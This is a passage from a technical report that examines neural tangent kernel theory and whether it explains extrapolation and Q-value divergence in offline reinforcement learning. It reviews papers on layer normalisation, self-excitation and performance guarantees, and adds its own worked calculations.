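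More data raises R₀ and can only lower λmin. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) quotes a width requirement for a two-layer ReLU network that grows like n⁴/λ₀⁴, where n is the number of training inputs and λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the network's kernel matrix. Doubling the data multiplies the required width by 16 even if λ₀ stays the same. For a million recorded steps, n⁴ alone is 10²⁴. Depth adds a factor that grows like the sixth power of the number of layers in one proof and exponentially in another.

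These widths are sufficient, but nobody has proved them necessary. Wenger and colleagues tested one of the conditions behind the n⁴ result on a problem with 16 training inputs in two dimensions. The condition limits how much the parameter gradients may change when the weights move as far as training could require. It failed at every width they tried, up to ten million units. In theory, the change in the gradients shrinks as m^(−1/6), where m is the width, so halving it takes 64 times the width. However, they moved the weights in random directions instead of following a training run, and the condition belongs to a theorem about the speed of a second-order training method. Its failure means that this proof doesn't apply, but the trained network could still be close to the kernel formula.

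### Learning rates, momentum and Adam

With a fixed kernel, one step of size η multiplies the misfit along an eigenvector of K by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. The misfit grows once η exceeds 2/λ, so the largest eigenvalue sets the limit. The limit given earlier from Lee and colleagues, 2/(λmin + λmax), is slightly stricter. For two unit-length inputs the eigenvalues add up to 4, which gives η < 0.5. For 1,000 unit-length inputs at right angles, the limit is 0.0062 if the loss is the total squared error and 6.2 if it is the average.

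These figures assume that the output formula contains the factor √(2/m). Standard software puts the scaling into the initial weights instead, and the kernel then grows in proportion to the width. Doubling the width therefore requires halving the learning rate to stay below the limit.

Above the limit, the linear model diverges. The real network may still converge, because its weights can move to a region where the eigenvalues are smaller, but this changes its kernel. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) discusses work on large learning rates in which very wide networks trained this way outperformed training with the fixed kernel. A related pattern, the edge of stability, can occur even when training starts below the limit: the largest curvature of the loss rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. With a fixed kernel and squared error, this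 rise could not happen because the curvature would be constant. *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that large learning rates and momentum carry the weights further from their starting values. Penalties on the size of the weights also pull the solution away from the start.

Momentum alone is compatible with the theory. It adds a multiple of the previous step to the current one, so in the linear model the coefficient vector β still moves only along feature vectors of training inputs and ends at the least-norm solution.

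Adam, the optimiser that most deep reinforcement learning code uses, breaks this property. It divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size. For example, suppose the linear function β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ is trained on one input, (10, 1), with label 1. Gradient descent from zero moves β in the direction (10, 1) and predicts 0.0099 at the new input (0, 1). Adam moves both coefficients equally and predicts 0.091, about nine times as much. Both fit the training label, but Adam's β is 29% longer.

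The Cauchy–Schwarz step in the distance bound works for any β, so using the actual length of β repairs the bound. In a network that stays close to its linear model, this length is the distance between the initial and final weights. The formula √(yᵀK⁻¹y) gives only the shortest possible length, so using it after training with Adam can make the bound too small.

### Scalings under which the features keep moving

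Width alone doesn't put a network in the NTK regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use the name lazy training for runs in which the loss falls substantially while the parameter gradients hardly change. Their criterion for squared error is that

(initial misfit) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

must be much smaller than 1, where both derivatives are those of the outputs with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by a large factor c multiplies both derivatives by c and divides the ratio by c, provided the initial output is zero. Almost any smooth model can therefore be made lazy, whatever its width.

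For a two-layer network whose sum over m hidden units is multiplied by a factor a(m), Chizat and colleagues bound the expected ratio by a multiple of 1/√m + 1/(m·a(m)). As m grows, this bound goes to zero if a(m) = 1/√m, as in the NTK derivation, but not if a(m) = 1/m. In the second case, the gradient for each weight is of order 1/m, so the output changes at a useful speed only if the learning rate grows in proportion to m. Each weight then moves by an amount that doesn't vanish, and the kernel changes at any width. An infinite-width limit still exists, but it isn't kernel regression with a fixed kernel. The µ-parametrisation, a scaling scheme for deeper networks, also allows features to change in the limit.

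Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings on a task in 100 dimensions where the labels came from a network with three hidden units. The test error rose as they added units to the trained network with the factor 1/√m, but stayed close to zero with 1/m.

They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the output multiplied by ten million, which made training lazy. A widened VGG-11 network reached 61.7% test accuracy, against 89.7% with ordinary training, and a widened ResNet reached 56.7%, against 91.0%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the kernel limit, since the lazy networks fitted only 61% and 55% of their training labels. In theory they had enough parameters to fit every label, but some eigenvalues were so small that doing so would have taken far longer. Other methods with fixed features reached 82% to 84%, so a fixed kernel need not do as badly as these two networks.

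When the features move, a different limit on the deviation is still available. The ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so any two-layer network without bias terms satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ a(m) · ‖v‖ · σ(W) · ‖x − x′‖,

where v holds the outgoing weights and σ(W) is the largest singular value of the matrix of incoming weights. This is a Lipschitz bound for any width, optimiser and learning rate, and it needs only the trained weights. Its weakness is its size under the NTK scaling. For 23 input dimensions and random initial weights, a(m)·‖v‖·σ(W) is about 23 with 128 units and 167 with 12,800 units, because it grows like √m. The NTK analysis avoids this growth by using the fact that training moves each weight only slightly. With a(m) = 1/m, the corresponding values are 1.4 and 1.04 before training.

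### Where finite networks match the kernel formula

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the theory. They trained 100 networks from different random starts on 128 examples, then evaluated the outputs along a straight line between two training inputs from different classes. Each network had three hidden layers of 8,192 units and a smooth activation, tanh. The average output and its spread across the networks followed the theoretical curves throughout training. This is close to a test of the deviation itself, but it covers only one line segment and uses very wide networks.

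Individual networks showed similar agreement with their linear models. These networks included a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on 256 images, and a residual network (one with connections that skip layers) with 1,024 channels in every layer, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The difference from the linear model shrank with width and grew with the size of the dataset. Most of the experiments used learning rates small enough for continuous motion to be a good approximation.

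Wenger and colleagues found that a three-layer network with a more ordinary width of 128 units per layer made very different predictions from its infinite-width limit and also gave different uncertainty estimates. Making the network ten times wider did not reduce these differences much. Q-networks for continuous control often have 256 units per layer, which is closer to the width in this experiment than to 8,192.

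Wenger and colleagues also tested an algorithm that takes its constants from NTK theory. The algorithm, NeuralUCB, repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward, and updates a network that predicts rewards. It prefers actions for which the predicted reward plus a multiple of the estimated uncertainty is high, and the theory gives a formula for the multiple. Even for a three-layer network, the multiple soon became so large that the algorithm did almost nothing except explore. On standard test problems it did worse than every alternative except choosing at random, and increasing the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. A small constant multiple worked best. The published constants were safe in theory but far too large to be useful, and offline algorithms that take a numerical limit from the distance bound risk the same problem.

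### How the kernel moves during ordinary training

Fort and colleagues tracked the kernel of a 20-layer residual network while it learned to classify CIFAR images. They treated two kernel matrices as long vectors and defined the kernel distance as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so multiplying a kernel by a constant doesn't count as change. The kernel changed very quickly in the first two or three epochs (passes through the data), then kept changing at a slower, steady rate, even when the learning rate stayed constant.

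To find out whether the changes mattered, they trained the full network up to some epoch, then replaced it with its linear model at that point and continued training the linear model. Switching after three or four epochs cut the test error to a third or less of the initial kernel's. Switching after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs gave about the same error as training the full network throughout.

Large steps caused only part of the full network's advantage. Fort and colleagues repeated the comparison at the lowest learning rate at which the full network still converged. The full network still had an advantage when they switched in the first few epochs, but not when they switched later. So a small step size is not enough to put a network of this width in the NTK regime.

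These results suggest a version of the bound that starts partway through training. Let f_s be the network at epoch s, w_s its weights and Φ_s(x) its parameter gradients at x. If the network follows its linear model from then on and ends at weights w, then

|f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ |f_s(x) − f_s(x*)| + ‖w − w_s‖ · ‖Φ_s(x) − Φ_s(x*)‖.

The second term has the same form as before, but √(r d) + 2d no longer bounds the feature distance, because the proof of that formula averages over random weights. One would have to use the trained network to compute the distance. NTK theory gives no limit for the first term, which covers everything the network learned before epoch s.

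The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the NTK as a useful diagnostic tool in practice, and lists transfer learning and architecture search among the uses of kernels computed from finite networks.

Wenger and colleagues also measured how much the weights changed when they trained networks on a sequence of tasks. The relative change went to zero as the width increased in a two-layer network, but it stayed large in residual networks trained to high accuracy, even at widths beyond those in practical use.

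### Tests of growth far from the data

According to the theorems on extrapolation, outputs grow along straight lines without layer normalisation and stay bounded with it. A finite ReLU network without layer normalisation has finitely many linear pieces, so its output must eventually follow a straight line along every ray, however it is trained. A finite network with layer normalisation on every path also has bounded outputs. Finding these two shapes in experiments is therefore not enough to confirm the NTK analysis, but experiments can show how soon the straight line begins and where the bounded outputs level off.

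The infinite-width results are also difficult to apply to all distances at once. Ziomek and colleagues extend the theorem of Lee and colleagues to inputs longer than 1 by choosing a wider network for longer inputs. The width in their argument grows with the square of the input's length, so no single finite width is enough for every input.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* reports that, across different training settings, trained ReLU networks quickly became linear along directions from the origin. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on three one-dimensional datasets, whose labels followed a sine wave, a straight line or a parabola. Over five random starts, networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line. Networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off, and the position of the normalisation in the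 network made little difference.

They also computed the kernels of these networks before training. The kernel values kept rising with the size of the inputs in networks without layer normalisation, but levelled off in networks with it. This agrees with the theory, but doesn't show how the kernels changed during training.

Their first practical test used 45,730 protein structures, each with nine measured features. They trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on those with larger surface areas. The label measures how far the atoms in two structures are from each other. R² is the share of variation in the labels that the predictions explain.

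| Method | R² on larger proteins | R² on held-out smaller proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation before both hidden layers | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Before the first only | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Before the second only | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| No layer normalisation | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| XGBoost | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The values are averages over ten random starts, with 95% intervals of at most ±0.02 for the networks. On the larger proteins, the mean squared error was 38% higher without layer normalisation than with it. Networks without it made more extreme predictions, and their errors grew fastest with surface area.

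Bounded outputs can't be the whole explanation. XGBoost's predictions are also bounded, because it adds up the outputs of decision trees that are each constant outside the range of the data, yet it had the lowest score on the larger proteins. Layer normalisation may have helped by changing what the network learned in some other way, or the level at which the network's outputs settled may have suited this dataset.

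The second test was to predict people's ages from photographs. Ziomek and colleagues trained on faces with four ethnicity labels (White, Black, Asian and Indian) and tested on faces labelled "Others". A fixed image network turned each photograph into features, which fed two trainable hidden layers of 128 units. Over 250 random starts, R² was 0.47 on the new group and 0.68 on familiar groups with layer normalisation before the first hidden layer, and 0.42 and 0.66 with it before both. Normalising only before the second layer did less well on the new group, but still clearly better than no normalisation. This is weaker evidence for the theorem than the protein test, because the theorem only limits outputs at great distances from the training points, and faces from a new group need not be far from the training faces in feature space.

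### Drift towards the average label

Image and text models often behave differently from the networks in the one-dimensional tests. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs tend to approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input, which for squared error is the average label.

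"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" trains convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets and tests them on altered or unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs, sketches and product reviews from a different source. It measures how unusual a test set is by training a small model to tell it apart from the training set. The easier the two sets are to tell apart, the closer the networks' outputs are to the constant output that minimizes average training loss. This trend holds for three different loss functions.

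One of their tasks resembles a one-step version of Q-learning. The network predicted the reward for each possible answer to a classification question, with +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is −3.5. A network that predicts these averages for unfamiliar inputs will therefore decline to answer them.

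Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the learned weights. Training makes the weight matrices respond mainly to the directions that the training data occupy. Unfamiliar inputs fall partly outside these directions, so their signal weakens from layer to layer until the network's constant terms determine the output. In the networks they examined, these terms produced roughly the average label. In the NTK regime, the weights barely move from their random start, so this mechanism should be absent.

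However, the fixed kernel can produce a similar drift in another way. Take n training inputs of length 1, all at right angles to each other, and a new input of length c at right angles to all of them. For the two-layer kernel without biases, the trained output is

f(x) = c · (y₁ + … + yₙ) / (n − 1 + 2π).

With 1,000 training inputs and c = 1, this is 99.5% of the average label. At c = 10 it is about ten times the average label. The output drifts towards the average as the direction becomes unfamiliar, and grows in proportion to the length. If layer normalisation follows the first linear layer, the factor c disappears and the output stays near the average at any distance. (This calculation is original to this report.)

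Ziomek and colleagues suggest a related way to reconcile the two sets of findings. They argue that the ReLU kernel is almost constant when inputs have very many dimensions and are not too large, and most unfamiliar inputs may lie in that region. The kernel is almost constant only if the average squared coordinate of the input is well below the bias variance σ_b² (0.01 in their experiments). Inputs rescaled to unit variance don't meet this condition, because their average squared coordinate is 1 in any number of dimensions. Right angles between inputs seem a more plausible explanation for such data.

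They add that most pairs of training inputs are close to perpendicular in high dimensions, so the condition in their proof of unbounded growth rarely holds. The output can still grow without limit when the condition fails, as in the example above, where all the inputs are perpendicular and the output is unbounded unless the labels add up to zero.

Ziomek and colleagues offer this reconciliation in their discussion of related work, but their main experiments don't test it. A test would vary the direction and length of inputs separately, in networks with different numbers of input dimensions. The image experiments can't resolve the question because pixel values have fixed limits, so the inputs never get very long. The theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues also assumes inputs of length at most 1.

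A Q-function whose outputs drift to the average over the dataset can still favor unfamiliar actions. In a state where every recorded action has a value well below that average, an unfamiliar action whose output drifts to it will rank above all of them. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the drift, including adversarial inputs, which are found by deliberately searching for inputs that mislead the network. Training a policy to choose actions with high Q-values involves a similar search.

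## Theory for Q-learning, where the training targets move

The results so far assume fixed labels. In Q-learning, each label r + γQ(x′) includes the network's own value estimate at x′, the next state paired with the policy's action there, so training the network changes its own labels. The distance bound still holds each time the network fits a new set of labels, but the bound's constant, the function norm, can grow without limit from one set to the next.

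### A series of regression problems

Li and colleagues treat training as a series of ordinary regression problems with stable labels. They also assume that C₁, the constant in their theorem, is finite over the whole series.

Assuming steady labels is a reasonable idealisation of a single round, but it leaves out how each round's solution depends on the previous one. That dependence determines whether C₁ is finite.

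In the NTK regime this dependence has a simple form. Hold the policy fixed, and let X be the recorded pairs, X′ the next pairs, r the vector of rewards and q the network's values at the next pairs. The labels are r + γq, and the trained function is f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (r + γq). Evaluating it at the next pairs gives the new q:

q ← M(r + γq), with M = K(X′, X) K(X, X)⁻¹.

Each row of M contains the weights on all the labels in the network's prediction of the value at one next pair. The network can start each round where the previous one ended and still reach the same solution as if it had restarted from zero, because its coefficient vector stays a combination of training features.

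Each round multiplies the difference between q and the iteration's fixed point by γM. So q converges to that fixed point from every starting value only if the spectral radius of γM (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1.

Convergence is certain if every next pair is in the dataset. The network has then already fitted the label at each next pair, so each row of M has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. As a result, the largest difference shrinks to at most γ times its previous size in every round. Methods that avoid evaluating out-of-distribution (OOD) actions keep training close to this case.

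### One transition that raises its own label

The numbers in this example and the next two are original calculations from the closed-form kernel. Suppose the dataset is a single transition from a pair x of length 1 to the next pair x′ = 1.1x, with γ = 0.99. A two-layer ReLU network without biases is homogeneous, so M is 1.1 and γM is 1.089. If all rewards are zero, the true values are zero too. But if an earlier error left the network with a value of 1 at x′, each round multiplies that value by 1.089, so it reaches about 71 after 50 rounds.

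If the reward is 1 and the value at x′ starts at zero, the values in the first three rounds are 1.1, 2.3 and 3.6. The value passes 100 in round 26 and reaches about 865 in round 50, even though no policy can be worth more than 100 when rewards are at most 1. The iteration has a fixed point at −12.4, but a positive reward can't give a negative value, and training stays at that point only if it starts there.

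The distance from x′ to the data is 0.1 throughout. In each round the deviation is 10% of the label, and the distance bound is 37% of the label. The bound holds in every round, but it grows with the label, so no finite constant bounds the deviation across all rounds. The same happens for any next pair on this ray more than about 1% longer than x.

A slower target does not prevent this. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the delayed copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the current network at each update. If the network fits its labels between updates, the growth factor falls from 1.089 to 1.000445. The value then doubles about every 1,560 updates, and their training runs last a million steps. The delay makes the labels nearly constant within a round, as their assumption requires, but the labels still drift in the same direction. (Averaging can help when an eigenvalue of γM is below −1,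 because the errors then change sign every round.)

### What a bounded kernel guarantees

If K(x, x) is the same at all inputs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |K(x′, x)| ≤ K(x, x), so the growth factor for a single transition is at most γ. An infinitely wide network has such a kernel if layer normalisation directly follows its first linear layer. With one-dimensional inputs x = 1 and x′ = 1.1 and a bias scale of σ_b = 1, the factor is 0.981, so the values converge.

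They may converge to the wrong values, however. If every step earns a reward of 1 forever, the true value is 100 at both inputs, but the network settles at 53.8 for x and 53.3 for x′. The deviation is only 0.47. But the label at x is

f(x) = 1 + 0.99 · (f(x) − 0.47),

and solving for f(x) multiplies the deviation by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99. The resulting error is 46. In ordinary regression with exact labels, a small deviation is harmful only if the true function changes sharply nearby. Here the true function is constant, and the error comes from reusing the slightly low value at x′ in every label.

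With more than one transition, a bounded kernel does not guarantee convergence. Suppose two recorded pairs lie on the unit circle at angles 0 and 0.01, and their next pairs lie at −0.09 and 0.1 respectively, so that K(x, x) is 2 at all four. As in the earlier example with conflicting labels, labels of +1 and −1 at the recorded pairs give an output of −1.526 at angle 0.1. By symmetry, the output at −0.09 is +1.526. One eigenvalue of γM is therefore 1.51, so any difference between the two values grows about 62-fold in ten rounds, even though each next pair is only 0.09 from the data.

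Such growth cannot happen if the absolute weights in every row of M add up to less than 1/γ. In this example they add up to 1.53. Anyone who can compute the kernel can check this condition, or the spectral radius itself, for a given dataset and policy.

### Self-excitation

Practical algorithms do not wait for the network to fit its labels before changing them. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, study the opposite extreme, in which the current network supplies new labels after every gradient step. Let u = f(X) − r − γf(X′) be the vector of differences between outputs and labels. They prove that, for very small steps of size η and as long as the policy's actions stay the same,

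u ← (I + ηA)u, with A = γK(X′, X) − K(X, X).

Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue of A the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure (SEEM). If it is positive, the differences grow. For a single transition, a positive SEEM means that γK(x′, x) is larger than K(x, x), so a step that raises the output at x raises the label by more. The gap between them widens, which makes the next step larger. They call this process self-excitation.

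For one transition, the condition is the same as γM > 1. In general A = (γM − I) K(X, X), so both kinds of training have the same fixed point, but the factor K(X, X) changes how fast they approach it or move away. In the example with two transitions, SEEM is only about 0.0017 because gradient descent is slow to learn a difference between two nearly identical inputs. Training one step at a time therefore also diverges, but much more slowly.

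The equation for u uses the network's current kernel, so it holds for one step at any width. Predicting a whole training run requires A to settle. Yue and colleagues assume that after some critical point the kernel changes only in overall scale and the policy's actions stop changing. They observed both in all their locomotion and maze tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, using three-layer networks of finite width. They don't know why either happens. During divergence, the policy's actions moved to the edge of the permitted range. This resembles the example with x′ = 1.1x, since a more extreme action makes the next state-action pair a longer vector.

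The scale of the kernel matters because a diverging network leaves the NTK regime. With a fixed kernel, divergence is exponential. In a finite ReLU network with L layers, multiplying all the weights by a large factor c multiplies the outputs by about c^L and the kernel by about c^(2L−2). Larger values therefore make the kernel larger, which makes the values grow faster still. Solving the corresponding differential equation gives

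‖u‖ ∝ (1 − C′ληt)^(−L/(2L−2)),

where t is the number of steps, λ is SEEM and C′ is a constant. This expression becomes infinite after a finite number of steps. For L = 2, the inverse 1/‖u‖ falls to zero in a straight line.

Yue and colleagues tested this with an agent that moves around a plane in steps of 0.01 and never receives a reward, so all true values are zero. They trained a network with 200 hidden units on 100 random state–action pairs, using stochastic gradient descent. A straight line fitted to 1/‖u‖ between steps 450 and 500 reached zero at step 605, when the network's values and weights became undefined. A three-layer network also followed its predicted curve. These tests support the shape of the growth curve, but they don't show that SEEM predicts its speed correctly, because the speed came from the fitted line rather than from a computed SEEM.

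The theory predicts slower growth with the Adam optimiser. Once the gradients keep pointing the same way, Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate η per step, however large the gradient is. The weights then grow in proportion to the number of steps t, and the outputs of an L-layer network grow in proportion to t^L. On the D4RL tasks, the outputs of three-layer networks did grow roughly as t^3. The proof assumes that the gradient already points along the weight vector.

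SEEM also worked as a warning sign. Across different discount factors, runs with a positive SEEM eventually produced values above one million. Within a run, the values stayed stable until SEEM rose to a large positive number. One maze run was less clear, because the values rose while SEEM stayed low, and the increase in SEEM appeared only after the kernel was normalised.

These experiments used TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, without its slowly averaged target network. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover such averaging. They also tested the usual safeguards one by one. Averaging the target and training two Q-networks each reduced divergence, but adding layer normalisation still improved scores considerably.

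### What layer normalisation changed

Yue and colleagues computed the kernel of a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units between a reference input at (0.1, 0.2) and other points in the plane. Without layer normalisation, a training step at the reference input moved the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as the output at the reference input. With layer normalisation, the kernel was largest at the reference input and fell with distance from it.

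They argue that layer normalisation reduces SEEM by removing very large entries from A, since the largest eigenvalue of a matrix can't exceed its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). This limits how large SEEM can be but doesn't prevent it from being positive, and even a small positive value is enough for divergence. In the example with two transitions, the kernel is bounded and SEEM is still positive. They describe the argument as intuitive rather than rigorous, so the evidence for layer normalisation is mainly experimental.

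On a dataset for Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, layer normalisation kept SEEM low and the Q-values stable. Weight normalisation, which rescales a layer's weights instead of its outputs, helped less. Weight decay and dropout made little difference. With batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs across a batch of inputs, SEEM started low but rose during training, and the Q-values oscillated.

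They then added layer normalisation to the Q-networks of existing offline algorithms. CQL lowers the values of actions outside the data, while TD3+BC and Diffusion-QL keep the policy close to recorded actions. The table below gives D4RL normalised scores. The first two rows are approximate totals over nine locomotion tasks with only 1% of the recorded steps, and the last two are for large mazes.

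| Algorithm and data | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| CQL, 1% of steps | 50 | 300 |
| TD3+BC, 1% of steps | 70 | 228 |
| Diffusion-QL, large maze ("play" dataset) | 1.6 | 72.7 |
| Diffusion-QL, large maze ("diverse" dataset) | 4.4 | 66.5 |

Layer normalisation barely changed the scores with all the locomotion data. The iteration for q suggests why. A full trajectory includes the next state and the action the agent took there, so the network has a label close to where it needs a value. With only a random 1% of the steps, that label is usually missing, and the network has to extrapolate.

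The position of the layer normalisation mattered on one of the maze datasets. On the "play" dataset, Diffusion-QL scored 0 with layer normalisation in the first or first two of its three hidden layers, 17.8 with it in only the last, and 72.7 with it in all three. On the "diverse" dataset, every position gave between 60 and 77. In the infinite-width theory, a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network bounds the kernel. The "play" result suggests that a bounded kernel does not explain the whole benefit, although one dataset is weak evidence.

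Yue and colleagues also tried online learning, in which the agent can correct its values by collecting new data. On two locomotion tasks, the SAC algorithm scored near zero without an averaged target network. Adding layer normalisation raised its scores to the level of standard SAC. Their theory does not cover this case, because new data keep changing the kernel matrix.

### Do small Bellman errors carry over to new actions?

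Two further theorems by Li and colleagues are meant to connect the distance bound to the quality of the learned policy. Both use the Bellman error, the difference between Q(x) and the expected value of r + γQ(x′), which is zero everywhere for the true Q-function. Training reduces the Bellman error on the data, but the policy may visit state-action pairs outside the data.

Their Bellman-consistent coefficient, an idea from Xie and colleagues, compares a distribution v of state–action pairs with the data distribution μ. It is the largest ratio of the mean squared Bellman error under v to that under μ, across all Q-functions the network can represent. Many older guarantees use the ratio of the probabilities under v and μ, which is infinite if the policy takes an action that never occurs in the data. The Bellman-consistent coefficient can remain finite in that case.

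Theorem 2 states that, in the NTK regime, this coefficient is at most U/ε_μ, where

U = E_v[ ( (1 − γ)|Q(x₀)| + R_max + C₁(C₂√d₁ + 2d₁) + (2 − γ)C₁ E(C₂√d₂ + 2d₂) )² ].

Here x₀ is the centroid of the dataset, and d₁ and d₂ are the distances from x and x′ to x₀. R_max is the largest reward, and C₂ is the square root of the largest input length. The mean squared Bellman error under μ is assumed to be at least ε_μ, which is positive. The proof compares Q(x) and Q(x′) with Q(x₀) and applies the distance bound to each difference.

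Li and colleagues justify the lower limit ε_μ by noting that networks approximate imperfectly, but they also assume the NTK regime, in which the network fits its labels exactly. If the rounds converge and the environment is deterministic, the Bellman error is zero at every recorded pair, so no positive lower limit exists. A better fit also weakens the theorem, since reducing the typical Bellman error on the data from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the upper limit on the coefficient a hundredfold. If v and μ are the same distribution, the coefficient is exactly 1, but the theorem's upper limit is at least R_max²/ε_μ.

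The theorem also can't be used to infer anything about new actions from the data. It bounds the Bellman error under v by U/ε_μ times the mean squared error on the data. The error on the data is at least ε_μ, so this bound is at least U, which already bounds the error under v however well or badly the network fits the data.

Measuring distance from the centroid also makes the theorem's bound looser at some recorded pairs than at pairs far from any data. In the line-walking example, with data at positions from −10 to −5 and from 5 to 10, the centroid is near position 0, in the middle of the gap. A recorded pair at position 10 is about 10 units from the centroid, so its bound is looser than that of a pair at position 0, which is about 5 units from the nearest data. Li and colleagues argue that their algorithm, DOGE, makes the distance terms small by keeping the chosen action close to the average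 recorded action for the current state, but this doesn't reduce the distance between the state and the centroid. At position 10, C₂√d₁ + 2d₁ is at least about 30, whichever action the policy chooses.

Theorem 3 limits the long-run gap in value between the optimal policy and the learned one to

2γ/(1 − γ)² · L · b + α/(1 − γ).

Here b is the largest Bellman error on the data over all rounds, and α measures the suboptimality caused by restricting the policies. L² is a weighted average of bounds on the Bellman-consistent coefficient for the distributions the policies reach after 1, 2, 3 and more steps.

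The coefficient is defined using the error between a function Q and labels that Q itself produces, but the proof applies it to the error between each round's function and labels from the previous round. In the example of the single transition with x′ = 1.1x, the network fits its labels exactly in every round, so the second kind of error is always zero at the recorded pair. If the episode ends after x′ without further reward, the true value at x′ is 0, but the network's value there reaches 865 after 50 rounds. Zero multiplied by any finite coefficient is still zero, so the coefficient cannot bound this error.

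Even if one accepts that step, the two theorems together do not give a useful limit for realistic discount factors. By Theorem 2, L is at least R_max/√ε_μ. The proof measures b as a root-mean-square error, so b is at least √ε_μ, and L · b is at least R_max. With γ = 0.99, the limit is then at least 19,800 R_max. But if rewards lie between 0 and R_max, no two policies can differ in performance by more than 100 R_max. The limit exceeds the largest possible difference for every γ above one third. The theorems therefore do not support the claim by Li and colleagues that DOGE has a tighter performance guarantee than methods that keep the policy within the recorded actions.

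### Guarantees that cover the whole of learning

Temporal-difference learning moves f(x) a small step towards r + γf(x′) each time, as in the analysis of self-excitation. It is safe if the data come from the policy under evaluation, in the proportions in which that policy visits each pair in the long run. In that case x and x′ have the same distribution. Let e(x) be the difference between f(x) and the fixed point of training, and δ the corresponding difference in coefficient vectors. With a fixed kernel,

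d‖δ‖²/dt = −2 E[e(x)² − γe(x)e(x′)] ≤ −2(1 − γ) E[e(x)²].

The inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz and the fact that e(x)² and e(x′)² have the same average. It implies that the distance to the fixed point never grows. *Neural Temporal-Difference Learning Converges to Global Optima*, by Cai and colleagues (2019), proves convergence for wide networks. Offline reinforcement learning usually violates the condition on the data because a different policy collected the data. For the transition with x′ = 1.1x, e(x′)² is 1.21 times e(x)². The argument fails when this ratio exceeds 1/γ², which is about 1.02.

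*VIPeR* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2023) proves a guarantee for data from a different policy. The tasks end after H steps, and each step has its own networks. Training starts with the last step and works backwards, so the labels for each step come from networks that have finished training. This removes the feedback that causes self-excitation. The algorithm clips the values to a fixed range. For each step, it trains several networks on rewards with added random noise and uses the lowest of their predictions, so its value estimates are lower where the networks disagree.

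Their Theorem 1 limits the gap in value between the optimal policy and the learned one. Apart from a small remainder, the limit is a multiplier times the expected sum of the uncertainties at the pairs that the optimal policy visits. The uncertainty at x is the square root of g(x)ᵀΛ⁻¹g(x), where g(x) is the parameter gradient at the start of training and Λ is λI plus the sum of g(xᵢ)g(xᵢ)ᵀ over the recorded pairs. A standard matrix identity gives

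g(x)ᵀΛ⁻¹g(x) = [K(x, x) − K(x, X)(K(X, X) + λI)⁻¹K(X, x)]/λ.

As λ tends to zero, the bracket becomes P(x)², the squared distance from the features of x to the nearest combination of training features. Nguyen-Tang and Arora set λ slightly above 1, which allows for noisy labels. P(x) is zero at any pair recorded at least once, but their uncertainty at a pair recorded n times falls only like 1/√n.

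Their theorem also gives distance to the data a role in a guarantee about learning. Λ is at least λI, so the uncertainty at a new pair x is at most the uncertainty at a recorded pair x* plus ‖g(x) − g(x*)‖/√λ. For small distances, this extra term grows with the square root of the distance, as in the distance bound. Their kernel, which comes from training only the incoming weights, gives an uncertainty of 0.71 with no data and λ = 1. At a pair with 100 records and no other data, it is 0.10, and at a new pair 0.1 radians away it is 0.21. (These figures are original calculations.)

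The guarantee needs strong assumptions. All inputs must have length 1, and the network's width must exceed a high-order polynomial in the number of samples, the horizon H and other quantities. The environment must also satisfy completeness, which means that for any function assigning next states values between 0 and H + 1, an infinitely wide network with weights below a fixed limit can represent the expected sum of the reward and the next state's value.

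Theorem 2 of Nguyen-Tang and Arora also assumes that the optimal policy visits any state-action pair at most κ times as often as the policy that collected the data. This rules out an optimal policy that relies on OOD actions. The gap is at most of order κH^(5/2)d̃/√K, up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of recorded trajectories and d̃ measures how many directions the data occupy in feature space. In the worst case, d̃ grows slightly faster than √K, so the bound does not shrink with more data. Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that d̃ can be much smaller in practice.

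The multiplier in Theorem 1 is large even in an easy case. Suppose the horizon is 10, there are a million possible pairs, and all 10,000 recorded trajectories follow the optimal policy through the same ten pairs. With a failure probability of about 10% and a weight limit of 1, the theorem bounds the gap at about 130, even though no policy can earn more than 10 because rewards are at most 1.

The experiments do not test the theorem directly, because Nguyen-Tang and Arora used networks with 64 units per layer, the Adam optimiser and no data splitting, while the proof requires separate data for each step. On problems with a single decision per episode, their algorithm did better than all the others they compared it with. One of those others computed its uncertainty from a full matrix of network gradients, but it did not always do better than a version that kept only the diagonal of that matrix.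 Nguyen-Tang and Arora take this as a reason to question how useful NTK-based uncertainty is in offline reinforcement learning.

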